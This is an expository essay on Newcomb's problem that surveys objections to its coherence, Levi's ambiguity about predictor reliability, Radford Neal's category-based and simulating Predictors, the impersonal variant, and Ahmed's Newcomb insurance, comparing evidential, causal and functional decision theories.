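Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, cut the large prize to $10,000 because he found it hard to say whether a million dollars would be a blessing or a curse. This change only raises the accuracy above which EDT recommends one-boxing from 50.05% to 55%. His main objection was that "no conceivable kind of situation" has all the features that readers naturally take the story to have. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory recommends one-boxing, came to a similar view. According to Slezak's *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), Jeffrey stopped accepting Newcomb problems as genuine decision problems and compared them to Escher's drawing of a staircase that looks right at every step but that nobody could build.

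José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life situations that philosophers offer as Newcomb problems and rejected them all. In 2018 he challenged anyone who disagreed to describe such a problem in full and to explain how a rational agent could come to have the probabilities it requires.

This objection is better than the common one, that nobody could predict people almost perfectly. *Newcomb's Problem*, an encyclopaedia entry, answers the common objection by pointing out that the problem raises the same issues if the predictor is a skilled human psychologist. But the agent must also believe that the psychologist's success rate applies to her, despite everything she knows about herself, and Bermúdez asks why she would. Physical impossibility alone wouldn't make the problem useless, since defenders of the theories apply them to any coherent case.

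### Whom the Predictor is right about

Isaac Levi pointed out an ambiguity in the word "reliable" in 1975, in a paper reprinted as Levi (1978), *Newcomb's many problems*. Suppose that 10,000 people play, of whom 100 take one box and 9,900 take both. Two very different Predictors could each be right 99% of the time:

| | Always forecasts two-boxing | Equally good with both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about one-boxers | 0 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
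| Correct about two-boxers | 9,900 of 9,900 | 9,801 of 9,900 |
| Correct overall | 99% | 99% |
| Average winnings of one-boxers | $0 | $990,000 |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $1,000 | $11,000 |

EDT recommends two-boxing with the first column's Predictor and one-boxing with the second's. Levi concluded that a high overall success rate does not determine whether to take one box or two. Even the second Predictor is right only half the time when it forecasts one-boxing, because it makes that forecast for 99 one-boxers and 99 two-boxers. The remedy is to state how likely each forecast is given each act, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* does.

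Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that the problem has a deeper ambiguity because people confuse two games. In the first, which they call Fearful, the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the agent sets the probability of each choice. She does best to take one box. In the second, which they call Realist, the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the agent sets the probability of each choice, which is the same whatever the forecast. She does best to take both boxes.

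Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. If the player's choice is statistically independent of the forecast, the Predictor's accuracy when she one-boxes is its chance of forecasting one-boxing, and likewise for two-boxing. These chances add up to 100%, so they can't both exceed 50%. The conflict is avoided only if she is certain to make one of the choices. Since the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy, they consider accuracy irrelevant, and they think the paradox disappears once someone specifies which game is being played.

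In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) replies that the Realist game leaves out the Predictor's skill, which defines the problem. Two-boxers don't need that game, because they hold that the choice has no causal influence on the forecast, and two things that share a cause can be statistically linked even if neither influences the other. Wolpert and Benford's graphs contain only the choice and the forecast, so they can't represent a shared cause. A mechanised graph can, because it adds a node for the agent's policy, and EDT and CDT still disagree when the problem is modelled that way.

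### Whether a predictable agent has a choice

Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what the agent should do if her character already determines it, though he softened this for cases where her character doesn't fully determine it. A forum essay, *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, argues that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about a perfect Predictor only because they place the decision at the wrong point, and that by the time the agent stands in front of the boxes, she is merely carrying out something already settled.

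A waiter who knows what a regular customer will order doesn't stop her from choosing her lunch. Neal requires only that the agent be free in the ordinary sense, meaning that she can reconsider and may reach a different conclusion. An agent who first hears of the problem in front of the boxes still has to work out what to do, even if someone else could have worked it out first. The objection that prediction rules out choice is stronger if she is certain that the Predictor is never wrong. Neal leaves that version aside because he doesn't see how anyone could be certain of it.

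A related worry is about what an agent can predict about her own choice. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, proposes restricting such predictions through a principle against circular choices, modelled on the rules that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid logical paradoxes. Newcomb's problem seems to survive this restriction, because EDT needs only probabilities conditional on each act, and CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the probability that the opaque box is full. Death in Damascus and the psychopath button are more vulnerable, because CDT's advice in those cases changes with how sure the agent is of what she will do.

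### Forecasts the agent can defy

In some versions with both boxes transparent, the Predictor fills box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box. Suppose an agent takes one box if and only if box B is empty. If the Predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and she takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and she takes one. Either forecast is wrong, so no Predictor could be 99% accurate about her. Neal mentions the opposite problem, with an agent who takes one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. Either forecast would then be right, and the problem doesn't specify which one the Predictor makes.

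Meacham avoids the contradiction by forbidding agents to follow defiant policies. Under Drescher's rule, the Predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing box B full. This is a better solution because it avoids the contradiction without forbidding any policy.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Correct forecast of her actual choice | Correct forecast of her response to a full box |
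|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | one box | one box |
| Take both | Take both | both boxes | both boxes |
| Take one | Take both | either | one box |
| Take both | Take one | none | both boxes |

The defiant agent is in the last row. The Predictor correctly forecasts that she would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves box B empty. She then takes only the empty box, which doesn't contradict a forecast about what she would do with a full one.

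*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains why this removes the circle. Under the first rule, the forecast depends on her choice, and her choice depends on the forecast, which she can see. Under Drescher's rule, the forecast depends only on her policy, which already assigns an act to each thing she might see. The circle doesn't require backward causation. Even the statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of cases when she takes one box, and empty in 99% when she takes both, is false of a defiant agent.

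The repair makes the Predictor's record harder to check, because when box B is empty nobody finds out what the agent would have done if it were full. It also shows that an author has to specify what the simulated agent sees. In his bomb case, MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, and Wei Dai pointed out that the updateless verdict depends on this.

### A Predictor that uses ordinary statistics

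Neal accepts Bermúdez's challenge. He lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. The participants are human beings, including people who think carefully and people who make each choice. The Predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future. It examines each participant and fills the boxes, and she then has ample time to decide. (This rules out a suggestion of Slezak's, that brain readings could reveal a choice about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of it.) She cares only about the money and plays only once. Two of the conditions are hard to satisfy:

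- The Predictor's accuracy, R, is the same for people who take one box and people who take both.
- Nothing the participant knows about herself changes her probability that the forecast is right, given either choice.

The predictor's reliability, R, doesn't have to be close to 100%. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong to presume that everyone would take both boxes if R were 60%. Leslie likewise reports that some people see good grounds for one-boxing even if the forecasts fail 15% of the time.

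Neal's Predictor sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. It knows what share of each category takes one box. In one of his invented examples, 80% of the population are in a category where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the Predictor forecast the majority choice in each category, it would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these two rates equal, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. It is then right about 77% of each group. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $770,000 under EDT, and two-boxing $231,000.

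Categories that better separate one-boxers from two-boxers give higher accuracy. If all the one-boxers belonged to one tenth of the population, and made up 40% of that tenth, R could reach about 94% accuracy.

The Predictor has to deceive people to collect the data. It tells a sample of them that it already has a certain accuracy, fakes evidence for this, and records their choices. If those choices don't allow that accuracy, it keeps trying lower figures until the claim comes true. Neal concedes that this process might end at 50%, but thinks that unlikely.

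In a 1992 experiment, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from earlier answers, and that 92% of one-boxers but only 17% of two-boxers had found the prize. There was no such program, and the stakes were about a dollar. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

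The condition about self-knowledge fails easily. In a story Neal discusses, a quiz-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that most such students take both boxes, so she can infer before she chooses that the box is empty, and even EDT recommends taking both. The condition holds if participants don't know their category, perhaps because it depends on a gene variant, or if nothing they know distinguishes the categories.

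Some failures hardly matter. Suppose R is 70% and two categories contain 80% and 20% of the population. A participant knows these sizes and her own category, but knows nothing about how people in either category tend to choose. On Neal's assumptions, she should put the chance of a correct forecast at about 72% if she is in the larger category and 63% if she is in the smaller. Both are far above the threshold at which EDT recommends taking one box.

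This is a good answer to Mackie and Bermúdez, because Neal's account of where a participant's probabilities come from involves nothing supernatural. Still, nobody has staged the problem, and a participant's private thoughts might always make her doubt that she is typical. Requiring equal accuracy also resolves Levi's ambiguity. A forecast based on someone's height and education doesn't stop her from choosing freely, just as an insurer's estimate of her accident risk doesn't stop her from driving carefully. The problem of a participant defying the prediction doesn't arise, because box B is opaque.

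### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal wants to show that two-boxing is right when the Predictor uses categories. He starts with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone favours smoking, and then supposes that the lesion affects which decision rule people follow rather than what they desire. He then turns to an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the Predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every participant's box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise fills none.

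Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A participant who thinks the two are equally likely, and considers herself typical, should treat her own choice as evidence about the share. If she takes one box, the probability that the share is 80% becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because her choice doesn't affect how many other people take one box.

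In this problem, one-boxers can't argue that two-boxers end up poorer, because two-boxers always get $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them, even though they expect to be poor. If most Torontonians take one box, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If most take both, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000.

A one-boxer can reply that the comparison should cover both possible kinds of city. If the two kinds were equally common and all cities were the same size, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in cities where the boxes are full. Neal recognises this pattern when he discusses prisoner's dilemmas played within several groups, and he answers that a player can't control which group she belongs to. This is the causal theorist's usual reply, and it won't persuade anyone who rejected it in the original problem.

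Neal also applies the impersonal problem to voting. In this example, a tolerant and conscientious liberal lives in a country where most conscientious people are conservative. She takes her decision to vote as a sign that other conscientious people will vote, but not as a sign of what anyone else will do. Under EDT, she should stay at home, because voting would be evidence that her candidate will do worse. CDT probably also recommends staying at home, but only because one vote is so unlikely to matter. EDT's reason does seem bizarre, and the example doesn't need a Predictor.

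For Newcomb's problem with categories, Neal argues that if the agent knew every influence connecting her choice with the forecast, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. He reasons that this is true whatever the influences are, so she should take both without knowing them. He suspects that one-boxing appeals to people because the influences are too numerous to imagine. Ahmed had already rejected this kind of argument. Before the agent learns about the influences, her choice is evidence about what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so an evidential theorist can consistently recommend one-boxing before and two-boxing after.

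A one-boxer can also deny that concrete detail favours CDT. In *Newcomb University*, a dialogue by Adam Elga, electrical outlets scan people's brains and run one of two programs depending on the result. Under the first, touching the outlet gives a shock and not touching it gives a worse one. Under the second, touching it plays a pleasant melody. A character called Causey reasons that touching is better either way, and gets a shock. Her companion walks past unharmed. Few readers will want to copy Causey. Neal could answer that a scanner this good would have to simulate Causey's thoughts, and he treats cases involving such simulation as a different problem.

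### When prediction requires simulation

Neal thinks no set of categories could make a Predictor right 99.99% of the time. A person's choice may depend on whether she happens to remember something, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To allow for this, the Predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. If it invited only people with well-known opinions about the problem, they would know their own opinions too and could infer what was in the box.

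Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. The agent then can't tell whether she is the simulation, and CDT recommends one-boxing by the calculation given for simulated agents in counterfactual mugging. He also has to assume that a simulated participant would care about the real one's winnings, which he considers natural.

If the Predictor ran three imperfect simulations and followed the majority, the player would do best to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 99.983%. She would then average eight cents more than $1,000,000. Neal doubts that anyone could copy a human brain accurately enough for near-perfect prediction. A program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy and predict perfectly, but he doesn't count that as the standard problem.

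If near-perfect prediction always involves a conscious simulation, the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing against a near-perfect Predictor is no evidence against CDT, because CDT already recommends one-boxing when the Predictor runs a simulation. Neal adds that FDT then has little to offer. When the Predictor uses categories, which don't model anyone's reasoning, FDT presumably recommends two-boxing, and its followers end up as poor as CDT's.

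This leaves out Predictors that model the agent's reasoning without creating a second mind. Neal admits that it is hard to say whether such Predictors are possible, but ordinary life suggests that they are. Someone who has often argued with a friend about Newcomb's problem can work through the friend's reasoning and predict the friend's choice fairly well, without creating a second conscious mind. FDT and CDT would still recommend different choices when facing a Predictor of this kind, even if it were right only 80% of the time.

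### Newcomb insurance

Two-boxers object that one-boxers could have done $1,000 better whatever the forecast. Ahmed devised Newcomb insurance to show that the same objection applies to CDT. The transparent box is empty, and box B holds $100 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

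| Plan | Forecast was one box | Forecast was both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast, the last plan beats the first by $50 and the second beats the third by $50. The first and third are the plans that bet "right", so an agent who uses CDT to choose a whole plan will never choose to bet "right". But if the Predictor is 80% accurate, then once she has taken her box or boxes, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5 and betting "wrong" is worth −$5, so by CDT she should bet "right". Whichever choice she made first, another plan would then have paid her $50 more.

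Neal replies that no Predictor could create this situation by ordinary means. An agent who chooses a whole plan has to decide between the second and fourth, and this choice is unstable. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, taking both looks better, and as she becomes surer that she will take both, taking one looks better. Neal imagines a display that shows her current choice and a clock that ends her deliberation at a moment she can't foresee. She keeps switching, and her final choice may depend on a passing thought about dinner. The Predictor couldn't forecast that from categories, so it would again need to simulate her. If she might be the simulation, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box and betting "right". That plan is ratifiable, pays nearly $125 on average, and leaves her no reason to change her mind before the bet.

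However, Ahmed also considers an agent who foresees that she will bet "right" and compares only the first and third plans. She takes one box if she thinks the Predictor is more than 50% likely to have forecast that, and leaning towards either choice makes her more confident in it. Her choice follows from her first guess, which a Predictor might well forecast from categories. Neal doubts that a first guess would last through long reflection, but if it does, Ahmed's complaint still applies to this agent.

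Someone could probably run Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale of two boxes at a dollar each, although Neal wonders whether his argument also shows that nobody could. If the seller puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, she needs only 55% accuracy to profit, and the rock-paper-scissors program they cite suggests that people are this predictable even when they have good reason not to be.
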